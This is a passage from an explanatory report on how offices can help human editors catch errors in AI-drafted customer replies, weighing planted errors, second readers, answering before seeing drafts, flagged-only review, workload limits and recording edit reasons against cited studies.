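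The researchers conclude that planting works by making targets seem more common. This is in tension with a remedy for automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is to give users accurate expectations of how well a system performs.

False alarms are another possible drawback because they can lead editors to make harmful changes. False alarms didn't increase in the letter searches, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. Six other measures in that study didn't improve detection.

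Artificial errors must also be realistic. According to Buser and colleagues, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Unlike a planted weapon, which exists only on the screen, a planted refund date could reach a customer if the software failed to remove it before the employee sent the reply.

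### Second readers

A second editor can catch what the first missed, but only if they don't overlook the same things. When they do, estimates from two editors are also too low. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an X-ray search experiment in which, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this system with one in which a single reader also saw many planted targets, keeping the total workload about the same. In their more realistic experiment, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, and people were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes under either system. Only 14 people did the initial reading, and none examined real mammograms.

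Reading everything twice takes a lot of time, so an office might recheck only a random sample. A sample is useful for measuring errors but stops few of them. The earlier sample of 200 untouched replies would include about 14 of the shop's 67 faulty ones. If a second reader caught half of those 14 before the replies went out, about 60 faulty replies would still reach customers.

### Writing an answer before seeing the draft

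An employee who has written "14 days" before reading the AI draft is less likely to accept a draft that says 30. Writing the answer first also reduces anchoring, because the employee forms an opinion before the draft can influence it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI systems use evidence from software tools, summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

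"To Trust or to Think" (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Those participants made short decisions. An employee who writes a whole reply before seeing the draft saves no time, which removes the main reason for having a draft. Writing down only the critical fact would take less time, but nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough to improve editing.

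### Sending only doubtful drafts to people

If software could flag the drafts that are likely to be wrong, editors could spend their time on those. But they might then never read the faulty drafts that the software fails to flag.

Sarti and colleagues' trained detector highlighted 62% of the planted errors, and translators who used it caught 60% overall. Translators who read everything without highlights caught 44%. If an office had shown editors only the passages the detector highlighted, and they had caught 60% of the errors there, they would have stopped about 37% of all the errors (0.62 × 0.60). They would have needed to catch 71% of the errors they saw to match the translators without highlights.

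The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error, but it also highlighted 16% to 20% of the text, most of which the translators left unchanged. Most drafts longer than a few sentences would therefore contain highlighted text to check. Selective review could work with a better detector, or where mistakes do so little harm that some drafts can go unread. The shop would still need to check a random sample of the drafts that skip review, because errors in them would otherwise go unnoticed.

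### Limits on workload

Editors with fewer drafts to check have time to look things up and fewer tasks competing for their attention. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Such rotation is an established precaution, but an office can't use it to work out how many replies one person can check well.

Giving editors more time may not be enough to help them catch more errors. Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search for longer didn't reduce misses in difficult tasks. A rule that keeps the "send" button inactive for 30 seconds could fail for the same reason, since an employee can wait without checking the refund policy. No experiment seems to have varied the number of AI drafts per editor and counted the errors that got through, so the benefit of limiting drafts to a particular number is unknown.

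### Recording the reason for an edit

Recording the reason for an edit makes the correction more useful later, though it doesn't help the editor catch the current error. When an employee changes 30 days to 14, a single click to give the reason could distinguish three situations that look the same in the edit pair.

| Reason | Use for oversight | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contradicted the policy it was given | Count it as an error caught | Train on the correction |
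| The policy was missing from the model's input | Add the policy | Wait until the model has the policy |
| The policy has changed | Update the input and check recent replies | Remove older examples that say 30 |

A brief remark can help a model repair a text. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers put errors into AI responses and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. It succeeded in 81.7% of cases without feedback and in 90.9% when a short message pointed out the problem without giving the answer. The experiment measured immediate repairs, not the effect of training on the remarks.

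In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller system with 40 of Airbnb's support agents. For each case, the agents compared two AI drafts, said whether they had used one and why, rated the documents behind it, and identified missing information. They covered more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 per agent per day. Training on this feedback raised the share of correct responses from 85.1% to 88.2%, compared with 86.8% after training on labels that Airbnb had collected separately from live work. Agents also used the new drafts more often. The researchers didn't test the effect of giving reasons separately, so the gain can't be credited to the reasons alone.

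Agents took a median of about one minute to say whether they had used a draft and why, and between one and two minutes for each of the other steps. Zhao and colleagues report that participating agents stayed about as productive as their coworkers, but these agents answered messages within hours, not in live chat. Agents' explanations were about as reliable when they waited until after the conversation to give them, but agreement with reviewers on missing information fell from 76.5% to 63.9%.

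Some editors will stop giving reasons for their edits. In Taylor's study, physicians had a form with four error types and a severity scale from 0 to 5, but completed it for only 4.7% of their notes. Zhao and colleagues warn of fatigue and suggest lighter labels, with "skip" as the default. Editors who choose not to skip may be unusual, in which case their reasons would not represent all edits.

Requiring editors to give a reason for each edit could discourage them from making corrections. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted more wrong values when they had to type the correct value to reject a wrong one, and a form that appears only after an edit also makes correcting more work. Letting editors give a reason with one optional click after the reply is sent would probably discourage fewer corrections, but nobody seems to have measured whether even that makes people edit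 less.
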